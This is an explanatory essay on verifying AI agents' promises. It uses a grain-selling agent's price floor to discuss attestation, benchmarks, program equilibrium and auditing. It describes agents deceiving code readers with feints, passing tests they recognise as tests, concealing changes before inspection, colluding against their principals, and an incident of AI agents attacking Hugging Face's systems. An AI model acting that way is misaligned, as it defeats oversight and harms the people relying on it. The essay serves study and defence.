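# Delegated verification of AI agents' commitments

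## What it takes to verify a commitment

Delegated verification means that someone other than the person relying on a promise checks it. This is common: a house buyer hires a surveyor, and a shareholder reads accounts that an auditor has signed. A newer case is a promise made by an AI agent, which is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks such as negotiating or buying with little supervision. Most people who depend on an AI agent cannot examine how it works, and would learn little from a technical certificate if its owner offered one. They need someone or something else to check for them, and they then depend on that checker.

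Suppose a farmers' cooperative hires an AI agent to sell its grain, and another firm owns the agent and runs it on that firm's computers. The cooperative will not take less than $200 a tonne. The agent promises never to sell below that floor and never to reveal it to a buyer. The first promise is about sales, which leave records of the contract, delivery and payment. The second is about what the agent tells buyers in conversations the cooperative does not hear. The second promise matters just as much, because a buyer who knows the floor has little reason to offer more than $201. The cooperative could lose nearly all it might have gained by bargaining, even if the agent never sold below $200.

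A commitment binds a party's own future conduct, and it is credible when others have good reason to expect the party to keep it. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* gives the standard example of a driver in a game of chicken who makes a commitment credible by visibly throwing the steering wheel out of the car. The other driver can see the wheel on the road and doesn't need to judge anyone's character. The grain agent has no comparable way to show that it is bound. It can say "I will not go below $200", but an agent that will sell at $180 tomorrow can say the same thing just as easily. The economist Thomas Schelling observed that the right to be sued gives a party the power to promise. Here the cooperative can sue only the firm, and only if it finds out that the commitment was broken.

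A model's weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that are set by training and determine how the model behaves. Anyone with the weights file can open it, but nobody can yet read it as a programmer reads code. *Perhaps it is more important to trust the people* likens the weights to a program's binary, the form meant for the machine. A hash is a short fingerprint that a public procedure computes from a file. Changing even one weight changes the hash, so the hash identifies the file, but it doesn't show how the model behaves. A digital signature is a mark made with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the private key's holder signed exactly this message, but not that the message is true. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, want agents and human participants to sign all their messages, so that no one can alter a message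 unnoticed or later deny having sent it.

The cooperative is the relying party, which depends on the promise and on the result of the check. Whoever checks on its behalf is the delegate. The firm is the prover, which must show that a claim is true, and the party that examines the claim is the verifier.

### Identity, property and conduct

An identity check establishes that the agent now bargaining is the one the cooperative agreed to. The agent's name can't establish this, because a firm can change the agent and keep the name. It might swap in a cheaper model at harvest time, or add a line to the prompt (the standing instructions that the model receives before any conversation) telling it to close deals quickly. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), a design for agents that deal across company boundaries, therefore requires that outsiders can check both the model and the prompt actually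 running, and lists the replacement of either as a threat.

A hash of the weights only partly identifies an agent. *AI Identity* (2026) points out that two deployments of the same weights are the same model even when they behave differently in context, and that one agent configuration may run as thousands of simultaneous copies. An identity check also becomes outdated when the agent changes. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) asks developers to announce material changes, such as fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), so that someone confirms the agent's credentials again.

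The cooperative can do little of this alone. The firm can email it a hash in a signed message, but the cooperative cannot tell whether the computer that answers buyers has loaded the file with that hash. Remote attestation, a signed statement from the hardware about which program is running, is meant to let it check this.

Even a perfect identity check doesn't show whether the agreed agent reliably keeps its promises. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) uses separate documents for identity and reliability. A credential records who is acting and with what authority, while a profile contains a bounded claim about reliability. Establishing a reliability claim requires a property check, which tests whether the agent has the promised disposition.

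Testing can partly verify that an agent will keep a commitment. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) put thirteen language-model agents through 1,800 simulated price negotiations each. Every agent had a reservation value, the worst price it was allowed to accept (for a seller, the lowest). The study counted the negotiations in which an agent named a price outside the permitted range, went past its reservation value or took an invalid action. Seven agents never did any of these, and the worst, Qwen3.6-Plus, did so in about 2% of its negotiations.

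That is encouraging for the floor promise, with some reservations. Zero failures in 1,800 independent trials is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate of about one in 600, and even that bound holds only if real buyers resemble the simulated ones. Behaviour in easy cases may also be a poor guide to behaviour in hard ones. One model, GLM-5.1, held out for a good price when a deal was possible but went past its own limit when no price could suit both sides. A cooperative that tested the agent only where a deal was possible would have missed this. The researchers could score the negotiations only because they had built the simulator and could see every hidden value in it. They point out that negotiation, unlike mathematics and code, has no built-in verifier. The cooperative has no simulator and no access to the weights, and could not easily tell a good test from a bad one.

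There are also tests for the secrecy promise, and one closely resembles the cooperative's case. In *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026), an agent sells a used Honda for an owner who asks $15,000 and would accept $12,000. The buyer opens by asking for the lowest price the agent would take. The agent passes if it counters above $12,000 without disclosing a minimum. It fails if it names the minimum or admits that one exists, and replying that it can neither confirm nor deny counts as an admission.

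A conduct check looks at what the agent did. The cooperative seems better placed to make this check because it has its own receipts, but they may not show the real price. If the contract gives a price of $205 a tonne and the firm returns $10 a tonne to the buyer as a freight rebate from another account, the grain has sold for $195, and the evidence is in books that the cooperative has no right to open. The secrecy promise is even harder to check, because doing so takes a full record of every conversation on every channel, and the firm keeps that record.

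Even if the firm hands over a complete and honest log, someone still has to recognise a leak in it. *Loyal Agents* (2026) describes failures in which the agent's reply was well formed and to the point but revealed a secret by adding a supporting fact that the other side had not asked for. For example, a grain agent might explain its refusal of a low bid by mentioning what the members voted for last week.

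The floor can also get out with no words at all. *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation* (2026) lists the ways: the timing of replies, the shape of the path along which offers fall, the size and rate of the concessions, and the number of rounds before offers settle. A small calculation shows how bad this can be. Let the agent open at $240 and in each round give up 30% of the distance between its current offer and the floor, a rule that Zhang and colleagues used as one of their simple baselines. Its first three offers are $240, $228 and $219.60. The steps down are $12 and $8.40, and the second is 70% of the first, so a buyer who suspects such a rule infers that the agent gives up 30% each time. If $12 is 30% of the distance, the distance is $40, and the floor is $200. In general, with an opening offer p and successive steps a and b,

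floor = p − a² / (a − b).

Three offers are enough. The agent has said nothing improper, and a search of the transcript for the figure 200 would find nothing.

Secrecy is also awkward to check, because whoever judges whether the agent revealed the floor has to know the floor, or at least enough to recognise it. The cooperative must therefore share its secret with one more party to find out whether the agent kept it.

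### Before the fact and after it

Identity and property checks happen before the sale, and give the cooperative a reason to expect good conduct or to refuse the agent. A check on completed conduct happens after the grain has gone, so it can be useful only if someone can still act on the result.

Suppose the firm would gain an amount g from a breach, a check would expose the breach in time with probability d, and exposure would cost the firm B. The breach is then profitable only if g is greater than d × B. Say a buyer would secretly pay the firm $5,000 for a favour. If the favour is a sale below the floor price, which an inspection of contracts and payments would catch 95% of the time, a penalty of about $5,300 is enough to make it unprofitable. If the favour is telling the buyer the floor price, which the cooperative would discover 5% of the time, the penalty has to exceed $100,000. The calculation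 also assumes that the firm weighs the gain against the risk. If an agent leaks information by mistake, a penalty helps only by compensating the cooperative and pushing the firm to build a better agent.

Tomašev and colleagues propose a way to collect such a penalty. Before starting, the party doing the work places a bond in escrow with a smart contract, a blockchain program that releases money under set conditions. The work is presumed good unless the client objects and posts a matching bond within a fixed dispute period. Disputes that software cannot settle go to a panel of human experts or AI agents. Errors found after the dispute period still damage the worker's reputation.

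This could work well for the floor promise, because comparing contracts with payments takes only days and the loss can be calculated by subtraction. It would work badly for the secrecy promise. The cooperative's evidence would typically be a string of sales at $201, which a weak market also produces, and the cooperative would have to stake its own money on the suspicion. The buyer also cannot unlearn the number. Even the loss of reputation depends on the identity check, because a firm loses little if it can retire a disgraced agent and register it again under a new name.

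A check made before the agent acts avoids these problems, but its main weakness is that its result can go out of date. The agent that passed in August may have a new prompt in September. The easiest arrangement for the cooperative is a barrier that blocks the forbidden act, such as a program that refuses to execute any contract below $200. The agent's disposition then hardly affects whether the floor promise is kept. Nobody has an equally simple barrier for secrecy. A filter that stops messages containing the floor price would still let through the three offers above.

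### Kernel and context

The barrier does not quite settle the matter of the floor promise. Every check has a kernel, which is the checking mechanism itself, and a context, which is everything that connects the mechanism's result to the promise people care about. The term "kernel" comes from computing, where it means the privileged core that the rest of a system depends on.

In the grain case the kernel is the few lines of code that compare a price with $200. An engineer can read them, test them on a thousand prices, and perhaps prove them correct. The context is a set of facts about the grain trade and the firm. Every sale has to pass through the barrier, the price on the contract has to be the net price, with no rebate behind it, and the tonne on the contract has to match the tonne on the truck. More work on the code would not settle any of these facts. The barrier lets the cooperative trust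 a short program and some claims about paperwork, which grain traders know how to investigate, instead of the disposition of an agent that nobody can read. That is an improvement, though people can usually be much surer of the kernel than of the context.

Formal proof makes it unusually easy to separate the logic of a commitment mechanism from the facts it depends on. *Lean-Verified Handshake* presents a commitment mechanism for AI agents with a proof that a computer has checked in the language Lean. The setting is the stag hunt, a game in which both players do best by cooperating but a player who cooperates alone does worst. The paper proves that an agent does better to attest that it will cooperate than to attest that it will defect, provided that an oracle, a source that reports on the agents, is truthful. It includes this requirement as an explicit condition in the mathematics and gives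 an example of an oracle that fails it. The logic is about as secure as a proof can make it, though researchers have found errors even in proof checkers. Whether a real oracle tells the truth is an empirical question.

Almost all the difficulty in verifying the secrecy promise lies in the context, because someone must first turn "never reveal the floor" into a specification, the precise statement the verifier checks against. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) tests personal agents that bargain for their users, and its scoring detects explicit disclosures. It does not score leaks through paraphrase or the path of concessions, so its figure for the harm from disclosure is, by the paper's own account, a lower bound. The used-car test is stricter and fails an agent for admitting that a floor exists. An agent that replied "I can neither confirm nor deny" could pass a search for the figure and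 fail the used-car test, with both checks working as designed. Neither check, as described, would catch a leak through the arithmetic of the three offers. The cooperative has to decide which of these disclosures it meant to forbid before it hires anyone to check.

### Who could do the checking

Tomašev and colleagues sort the verification of finished work into four kinds. The client may inspect the result directly, or a trusted third party may audit it. The worker may supply a cryptographic proof that a particular program ran correctly. Or several agents may each report a verdict, with those in the majority receiving a reward. The cooperative can directly inspect only its own receipts. To check the rest, it needs a delegate: a human auditor with access to the firm's logs, a certification body, attested hardware, a cryptographic proof with software to check it, or another AI model that reads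 every conversation. It might also send its own agent to examine the seller's. Game theorists have worked out this idea for programs that can read one another's code, and call it program equilibrium.

Each of these removes the cooperative's need for one kind of trust but creates a need for another. In the scheme of *AgentDID* (2026), for instance, a qualified issuer verifies an agent's claims and signs a credential. The cooperative's software could quickly confirm the signature, but not that the issuer had tested the agent competently, or at all. The trusted base of a check is everything that must work or be honest for the check's result to hold, and no delegate eliminates it entirely. As *Perhaps it is more important to trust the people* puts it, at some depth "checking stops and reliance continues". For any delegate, the cooperative needs to know what it must still take on trust after the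 delegate reports, and whether that is easier to trust than the agent was.

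## How far AI agents can verify one another

Two AI agents that deal with each other might not need a delegate if each could read the other's program, because each could then work out what the other would do before acting itself. No auditor can offer the farmers' cooperative such a direct check. Game theorists have studied such agents for more than twenty years, and their results are the standard for judging any check made through a delegate.

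### Programs that read each other

Suppose the agent selling the cooperative's grain meets a buyer's agent that it will never deal with again, and no court will hear a complaint from either side. The seller's agent can ship the agreed grade of grain or a worse one. The buyer's agent can pay in full or invent a reason to pay less. Each must choose before seeing what the other has done. The table gives the gains in thousands of dollars, with the seller's first.

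| | Buyer's agent is honest | Buyer's agent cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller's agent is honest** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Seller's agent cheats** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

This is the prisoner's dilemma, with the payoffs used in the experiments in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026). The seller's agent gains by cheating whatever the buyer's agent does. It gets 3 instead of 2 if the buyer's agent is honest, and 0 instead of −1 if the buyer's agent cheats. The buyer's agent faces the same payoffs, so both cheat and get 0, although each would get 2 if both were honest. Promising to be honest doesn't help, because each agent still gains by breaking the promise. Mutual cheating is the game's only Nash equilibrium, an outcome from which neither player can gain by changing only its own choice.

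In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz described games in which each player submits a program instead of choosing an action. Each program receives the text of the other as input, and then both programs act. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs such that neither player could gain by submitting a different program.

In Tennenholtz's simplest example, the buyer and the seller submit identical programs. Each program compares the other's text with its own, and is honest if they match and cheats if they don't. Both are therefore honest, and each side gets 2. If the buyer submits any other program, the seller's program cheats, so the buyer gets 0 if its new program cheats and −1 if it is honest. Both are worse than 2, so the buyer has no reason to change programs, and neither does the seller.

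The test compares the programs' text literally, so a program that behaves identically but names one variable differently fails it, and two programs that would both have been honest cheat each other. Firms that write their agents separately will never arrive at the same text, so they would have to agree on it first. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, cite earlier researchers who found the test too fragile for practical use. The test also doesn't rule out mutual cheating. Two programs that always cheat are a program equilibrium too, since honesty towards such a program only loses money.

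### Agents that look for a proof

Critch and colleagues studied agents that judge another program by what it will do, regardless of how it is written. One of them, DUPOC ("defect unless proof of cooperation"), searches for a mathematical proof, at most k characters long, that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. CUPOD ("cooperate unless proof of defection") searches within the same length limit for a proof that the other program will defect, and cooperates unless it finds one. In the grain example, cooperating means being honest and defecting means cheating. As long as the proof system proves only true statements, nobody can cheat DUPOC while it is being honest, and CUPOD never cheats an honest partner.

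With a proof-length limit of ten characters, CUPOD cooperates with a program that always defects, because a proof that the program defects does not fit. With a limit of a billion characters, around 200,000 pages, CUPOD finds the proof and defects.

For large enough k, two copies of DUPOC cooperate with each other. This is surprising because each copy cooperates only if it can first prove that the other will, which depends on what the other can prove about it, and so on without end. The search for a proof seems bound to fail, and when Critch and colleagues asked about a hundred computer science graduate students and faculty members, around 95% answered that both copies would defect. Two CUPODs do defect, even though they seem much more generous than DUPOCs.

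The explanation is Löb's theorem, a result in logic. Let p be the statement "DUPOC cooperates with its copy". If a short enough proof of p exists, the search will find it and DUPOC will cooperate, which makes p true. The proof system can prove this conditional. According to Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if p is provable, then p is true" can also prove p. So a proof of p exists, and a version of the theorem for proofs of limited length shows that the search will find it if k is large enough. The same argument, with "defects" in place of "cooperates", shows that two copies of CUPOD will defect against each other.

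Specialists get these cases wrong too. Critch and colleagues set an easy exercise about a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my partner defects". They answered that it cooperates with a partner that always cooperates. Duclaux and colleagues refuted this, again with Löb's theorem. In logic, an "if … then" statement is true whenever its "if" part is false, so a proof that the program will not cooperate also proves the statement and makes the program defect. Its defection is therefore self-fulfilling, even against a partner that always cooperates.

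Duclaux and colleagues also settled what happens when DUPOC meets CUPOD, which the earlier paper had left open. In their proof system, swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns any proof into another of the same length, and turns DUPOC into CUPOD. The two programs must therefore do opposite things. No program can exploit DUPOC, so DUPOC must be the one that defects. At the payoffs above, DUPOC, which cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other program will cooperate, gains 3, while CUPOD, which cooperates by default, loses 1.

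Searching through every possible proof takes time that grows exponentially with the length of the proof, and Duclaux and colleagues reasoned about what their programs would do because running them was impractical. The programs are a few lines long, but the computer-checked mathematics that settles their encounters, most of it written by language models, runs to about 159,000 lines. Two of the 36 possible pairings among eight programs still depend on an unsolved problem about the length of proofs. Critch and colleagues point to a sensible way to avoid a long search, which is to put the right proof first. Checking a proof is far easier than finding one, so whoever wants to be trusted can do the work of finding it.

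### Would people be left out?

These results suggest a worrying argument that people would be left out of the trade that most depends on trust. Critch and colleagues note that DUPOC rewards partners whose cooperation it can verify, but not programs whose "spaghetti code" is too tangled for it to analyse. They were writing about programs and institutions, but a person is even harder to verify, having no source code to hand over. Suppose a farmer deals directly with a buyer's agent that works like DUPOC. The agent finds no proof that the farmer will be honest, so it cheats. The farmer loses 1 by being honest and gets 0 by cheating, while two agents that can read each other get 2 apiece. Farmers would learn to avoid such agents, and the agents would look for partners they could read.

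A simulation by Duclaux and colleagues gives this some support. It used eight programs, and those that earned more than the average became more common. Every population they simulated from a random starting mix ended in full cooperation. DUPOC sometimes survived alone, but more often it survived alongside a program that always cooperates and one that cooperates with anyone who would cooperate with that program. So a program that always cooperates can prosper among these others, provided that they can see what it will do. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, applies similar reasoning to how people, who for now hold most of the power, treat AI models. In that setting, a model earns a standing that an unreadable model cannot if people can establish that it cooperates conditionally.

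The argument is weaker than it looks, even if agents really can read one another. An agent that turns away an honest farmer gives up a profitable deal. Suppose an agent that means to deal honestly meets a farmer who will be honest with probability q. Its expected gain is

2q − (1 − q) = 3q − 1,

compared with 0 for walking away. Dealing is worthwhile whenever q is above one third. If the agent is 90% sure of the farmer, it expects 1.7, and perfect verification would add only 0.3. Shutting people out makes sense only if they are quite unreliable or if being cheated costs much more than in this example. The farmer can do the same sum about the agent, and a delegate's job is to raise the farmer's q.

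People can also make commitments that an AI agent can check, even though the agent can't inspect their reasoning. For example, a farmer could put a deposit into escrow under a short program that pays the buyer if the grain fails an inspection. The buyer's agent has to understand the program and trust the inspection, but it can largely ignore the farmer's character. People are at serious risk of being excluded from agreements mainly when their promises can't be tied to a deposit and a test, such as a promise not to reveal a floor price.

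### How well agents read programs

The argument also assumes that agents can read one another's programs well enough to act on them. An early trial, a 2013 tournament for programmers, had discouraging results. Each program received its opponent's source code and played a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Of the 21 entries listed in *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results*, the top three, with 39, 38 and 36 points, ignored the opponent's code and played at random, though the winner was biased towards defecting.

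That result is less damning than it sounds, because the organiser ran the tournament only once and luck played a large part. Three programs that all cooperated with everybody scored 24, 26 and 28. When a reader ran the contest another hundred times, the original winner, which played randomly, had the third-highest average, and the other two random programs fell to sixth and seventh. Second place went to a program that, by another reader's analysis, in effect always defected. This does not vindicate the programs that tried to read their opponents, many of which failed for mundane reasons. For example, one crashed whenever it simulated an opponent that used a particular common command.

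A commenter on the results saw a deeper obstacle in Rice's theorem, which shows that no method can determine, for every program, whether it has a given nontrivial property of behaviour. A particular program may still be easy to analyse, especially if its author wrote it to be. Verification between programs therefore depends a good deal on the cooperation of the inspected program's author.

Language models have made reading code far easier. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models 239 programs that people had written for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The models had to predict whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against a partner that always cooperated. The researchers removed the comments and disguised the programs' names so that the models would have to follow the logic rather than recognise a famous strategy by name. The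 best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time, and 84% of the time when random strings replaced every name in the code. Programs that made random choices were harder to predict, the same feature that helped the random entries in 2013.

Newer models would presumably do better. But these were library programs, written by people with no reason to mislead a reader, whereas an agent that stands to gain from cheating has one. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also studied deception by having copies of one model, Kimi K2, write programs to play against each other. They ran the experiment ten times, with ten rounds of rewriting each time. Before each rewrite, a copy saw its opponent's code from the previous round. The researchers told some copies to maximise their score, some to do so without deceiving anyone, and some to deceive where it helped. Only the copies told to deceive made much use of feints,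 meaning code that seemed designed mainly to mislead. Those copies did not do substantially better than their opponents, which is somewhat reassuring.

The researchers used the average scores to model which kinds of agent would spread through a population in the longer run. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones. In a more complicated coin-collecting game on a grid, purely self-interested agents displaced both. Being able to read each other's code evidently does not guarantee that agents will deal honestly. The programs also examined their opponents' code most in the first round and much less afterwards, as the models came to rely heavily on strategies based on the record of play.

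In Glass's *Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, each player writes its strategy in plain English instead of code. One player, the dictator, either splits a sum of 60 equally or keeps it all, and its strategy may depend on the text of the recipient's strategy. Glass wrote nine strategies, about five hundred words in all, and had the language model Claude Opus 4.6 read each pair and decide what the dictator would do. Each additional unit of money is worth less to a player than the one before, so a dictator who shares loses only about a fifth as much value as the recipient gains.

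The strategy with the highest total, 59.1, shared with exactly those who would share with it. Always sharing came eighth with 48.1, and always taking came last with 40.4. Two other leading models repeated the 81 decisions and agreed with the original judge on 79 and 78 of them. So language models can apply short written commitments to one another consistently without the proofs that DUPOC requires.

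The game gets this result partly because it includes a delegate. A single model, the judge, interprets both players' strategies and carries them out, so a player cannot publish one strategy and follow another. Some of the cooperation also comes from the judge's choices. When two players each promise to share if the other would, mutual sharing and mutual taking are both consistent with what they wrote, and the judge chose sharing. Glass warns that outside the game, players can misrepresent their strategies.

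### The program shown and the program that runs

In all these experiments, the code or text that a player reveals actually determines how it acts. In the grain trade, however, the buyer's agent, like the cooperative with its emailed hash, could not tell whether the program it had read was the one the firm was running.

Duclaux and colleagues prove that if each player can always replace its program with another that acts differently but looks the same to its opponent, the stable outcomes are exactly those of the ordinary game. In the prisoner's dilemma, this means both sides cheat and get nothing, however good their programs are at reading each other's code. Testing the other agent helps only partly, because an agent that can tell a test from a real sale can behave well in the test. Agents need a trustworthy link between the code they see and the code that runs, which attested hardware is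 meant to supply. The link need not be perfect to be useful. When Duclaux and colleagues gave programs partial information about their opponents, better information led to more cooperation.

Even if the link is sound and the buyer's agent knows exactly which weights and prompt it is dealing with, the experiments on short programs don't show that it could predict what the seller's agent will do from a prompt and billions of weights. Leskelä observes in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* that early writing on AI often assumed compact, elegant designs that similar minds could inspect. Systems produced by large-scale training may be as opaque to one another as human brains are. Being much more complex than the system you are examining is evidently not enough to understand it. Biologists know the full wiring of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, but after years of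 work they still can't use it to explain most of the worm's behaviour.

Leskelä suggests that humans could turn out to be much better at credibility than independently trained AI systems. Humans share an evolutionary history and have adapted to judge and signal trustworthiness, whereas AI systems from different developers may have little in common. If Leskelä is right, the exclusion argument is wrong about who has the advantage, at least for a while. Leskelä also thinks that later systems might redesign themselves to be easier to inspect if being trusted brought them enough trade. That is possible, but nobody has built such systems.

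Verification is even harder when agents differ in ability. A more capable agent may be able to hide its intentions from a less capable one, and even an agent without a general advantage could do so if the other has a blind spot in one area. A thorough inspection of an agent also doesn't cover what it did beforehand. Leskelä gives the example of an agent that secretly changes something in its surroundings and then makes itself fully readable. Inspecting the grain firm's agent would likewise miss a secret rebate arranged before the firm offered it for inspection.

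### An arbiter and chains of trust

Leskelä proposes two ways for agents that cannot read one another to make credible commitments, both of which are forms of delegation. One is an arbiter, a system with far more computing power than any of the agents that use it. It would only judge whether an agent means to keep a commitment. It would not punish anyone, which might make it acceptable to agents that disagree about what the rules should be. Several agents of similar ability would build it together, watching one another so that none could secretly bias it. AI laboratories could also set one up, or an agent that others already found unusually credible might take on the role.

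The arbiter would have to be very capable, and it would probably still have to infer an agent's honesty from its history and small inconsistencies in its behaviour as well as its internals. It would also have to keep growing as its clients improved. The clients would support the arbiter out of what they gained by trusting one another, and Leskelä is not sure that these gains would be enough. They might be if agents needed the arbiter only during an early, unstable period.

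A further difficulty is that the arbiter has to be much more capable than its clients, and a large gap in ability allows a system to conceal things from those who inspect it. Building the arbiter jointly protects against sabotage by one of the builders, but much less against a mistake they all share or against changes in the arbiter as it grows. The clients would be relying on a system they could not check for themselves, much as the cooperative relies on an auditor.

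The less demanding proposal is to pass trust along a chain. For example, agent A can trust B because they share many internal parts, and B can trust C because they have dealt with each other for a long time. A and C cannot assess each other directly, but they can verify an agreement through B. Leskelä suggests that trust is largely transitive, so such networks could spread it using a reasonable amount of resources.

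How far verification can spread depends on the stakes. Suppose each link is 90% reliable, the links fail independently, and one failure is enough for the promise to fail. A chain of two links is then 81% reliable, and a chain of ten about 35%. With the payoffs used so far, an honest dealer needs reliability only a little over 33%, so ten links would be just enough. But if the dealer loses 10 instead of 1 when cheated, it needs more than 83%, and even A's two-link chain to C is too weak. Links based on past dealings also tend to be weakest when the stakes are high because, as Leskelä points out, most agents would be honest at low stakes, whatever they would do at high ones. B's long experience of C in small transactions is therefore weak evidence of how C would behave in a large one.

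### What is left of the advantage

Agents have an advantage when the commitment is contained in something short. A language model can read an escrow program or a page of written terms in seconds, and a proof-checking program can confirm a proof that would take a person weeks to follow. The cooperative can gain much of the same advantage by having a model read the escrow program for it, but it must then trust the model.

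Agents can also recognise copies of themselves. Two agents could compare hashes of their weights and prompts, which is Tennenholtz's test applied to a neural network, and neither would need to understand the network to do it. People have nothing comparable. But matching hashes are weaker evidence than matching programs were in the game, since copies of a language model can behave differently in different contexts. (If copies do cooperate reliably, they may do so against the people they work for, which is why Duclaux and colleagues treat cooperation between AI agents as possible collusion.)

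Otherwise, an AI agent needs much the same help as the cooperative. It needs hardware or an inspector to establish which program the other side is running, and someone better equipped to judge how a large network will behave. It could make better use of these delegates' reports than a farmer could, because it could check signatures and proofs itself. But it would still have to send a sample to a laboratory, as the farmer would, to find out whether the grain in the truck was of the agreed grade.

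## The case for human auditors and certification bodies

Supporters of human auditing want specialists to inspect AI on the public's behalf, as they already do for the company accounts, aircraft and medicines that people rely on but could never inspect themselves. These specialists have access that the public doesn't, and they risk their reputations and a lawsuit if their work is careless. The laboratory that grades the grain does the same job for the cooperative and the buyer. Neither can see how much protein a truckload contains, and neither knows much about the laboratory's instruments, but both accept its certificate and use it to settle the price.

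Access matters most for the secrecy promise. To show the public that its agent never reveals a client's floor, the grain firm would have to publish the agent's conversations, and readers could then work out the floors of all its clients. An auditor can read the same conversations under a confidentiality agreement and publish only a conclusion. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal led from the auditing institute AVERI, likewise argues that openness alone cannot produce well-founded trust in the companies that build the most advanced models, because much of what outsiders would need to know is legitimately confidential and takes an expert to interpret.

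Reputation restrains an auditor more than it restrains an agent whose owner can rename it, because an auditor's business depends almost entirely on its reputation. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* gives the example of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that signed off on Enron's books and collapsed as a result. Whether fear of such a collapse keeps auditors honest is disputed. The cooperative may also be able to hold the auditor liable, which would give it a second party to sue.

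One audit can serve many clients. Suppose a thorough audit of the grain agent costs $60,000. No single cooperative would pay that to protect one harvest, but if the firm sells grain for 300 cooperatives, the cost comes to $200 each.

The best argument for a human auditor, though, is that much of what the cooperative needs to know isn't in the model. For example, there might be secret rebates, or an employee might phone a buyer and mention the floor. An auditor can compare contracts with bank statements, write to buyers to confirm what they paid, and ask who at the firm can see the floor. Accountants have done this sort of work for generations, and it doesn't require understanding a neural network. In the terms used earlier, an auditor is the delegate best suited to checking the context.

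There is also some evidence that outsiders find faults in the models themselves. Brundage and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart tested models before release and found safety problems, which the developers then addressed.

### What an audit would involve

Brundage and colleagues use "verification" to mean confirming whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true, and "evaluation" to mean measuring or analysing how a system or company behaves. The audits they propose include both. The cooperative mainly wants verification, but the auditor can't look up an agent's disposition, so it will have to evaluate the agent first.

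The auditor first settles the scope. The firm's agent includes a language model, a prompt, the software that sends its messages, and employees who can intervene, so testing the model alone is not enough to show that the agent keeps secrets. Brundage and colleagues call it an abstraction error to draw a conclusion about the whole from one component examined in isolation. Too narrow a scope can make an audit useless even when everyone complies. New York City passed a law in 2021 that mandates audits of AI hiring tools, but its scope seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much, according to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026).

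Next comes access. The table sets out what each kind would add in the grain case.

| What the auditor can examine | What this adds | What can still escape |
|---|---|---|
| Replies to queries only | The auditor can bargain with the agent as a buyer would | The firm may give real buyers a different agent |
| Weights, prompt and surrounding code | The auditor can run a private copy thousands of times, with any floor | Staff may contact buyers themselves |
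| Training records | The auditor can see what the training rewarded, such as closing deals quickly | The agent may behave differently in situations unlike its training |
| Logs, payments and staff | The auditor can trace rebates and ask who sees the floor | The firm may have a deal that nobody recorded and nobody admits |

Giving auditors more documents does not always help them. Krywko interviewed Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, for *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* Chiodo thinks an auditor with a million documents gets as little done as one with none, and says, "These auditors need access to people, primarily." An engineer at the grain firm could mention in a minute that there are two versions of the prompt, which an auditor might never discover from the files.

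Access to training matters because some problems appear long before a model is finished. In 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final model could not have caught this, because it happened much earlier in development. Apollo's business is evaluating models and it wants this kind of access itself, but its point about timing seems right. If the grain firm rents its model from a developer, though, it has no weights or training records to show. The auditor must get them from the developer or rely on someone else's audit of the developer. Brundage and colleagues say that an audit of a company building on a frontier model is fully credible only if someone has audited that model too.

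The auditor then runs tests and examines records. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own measures instead of confirming results on measures the company picked, and to protect the criteria from gaming. Much of the work of checking the floor promise is ordinary sampling. Suppose the firm made 1,000 sales last year and the auditor traces 60 of them, chosen at random, from contract to bank account. If 50 of the 1,000 sales had a secret rebate, the sample has only about a 4% chance of containing none of them. If 10 had one, the chance is about 54%. The auditor would probably discover a habit of cheating but could easily miss a few large favours, and so should also look at the biggest sales individually.

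Reading an agent's logs is slower, but investigators have done it. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, went through thousands of log entries as part of the inquiry into the Hugging Face attack, according to 凤凰网's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026).

An auditor's opinion has to make clear how much the auditor took on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to show this. AAL-1 matches the best current practice, and they recommend it as a baseline for frontier AI. At this level the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and draws conclusions mainly about a particular system. At AAL-2, their near-term goal for the leading developers, the auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and examines the company as a whole. Auditors take progressively less for granted at AAL-3 and AAL-4, and at AAL-4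 they can rule out material deception by the company. The paper describes both levels as not yet feasible.

That is a problem for the cooperative, because deception is what it fears. A firm that hides a rebate, or sells the floor price for $5,000, deceives its auditor as well as its client. But even financial auditors don't rule out deception, and an audit can be worth having if it only makes deception harder. In the earlier example of a $5,000 favour, an audit that raised the chance of discovering a leak from 5% to 30% would cut the penalty needed to deter it from $100,000 to about $16,700. A grain firm is also far smaller than a frontier developer, so an auditor could examine much more of it.

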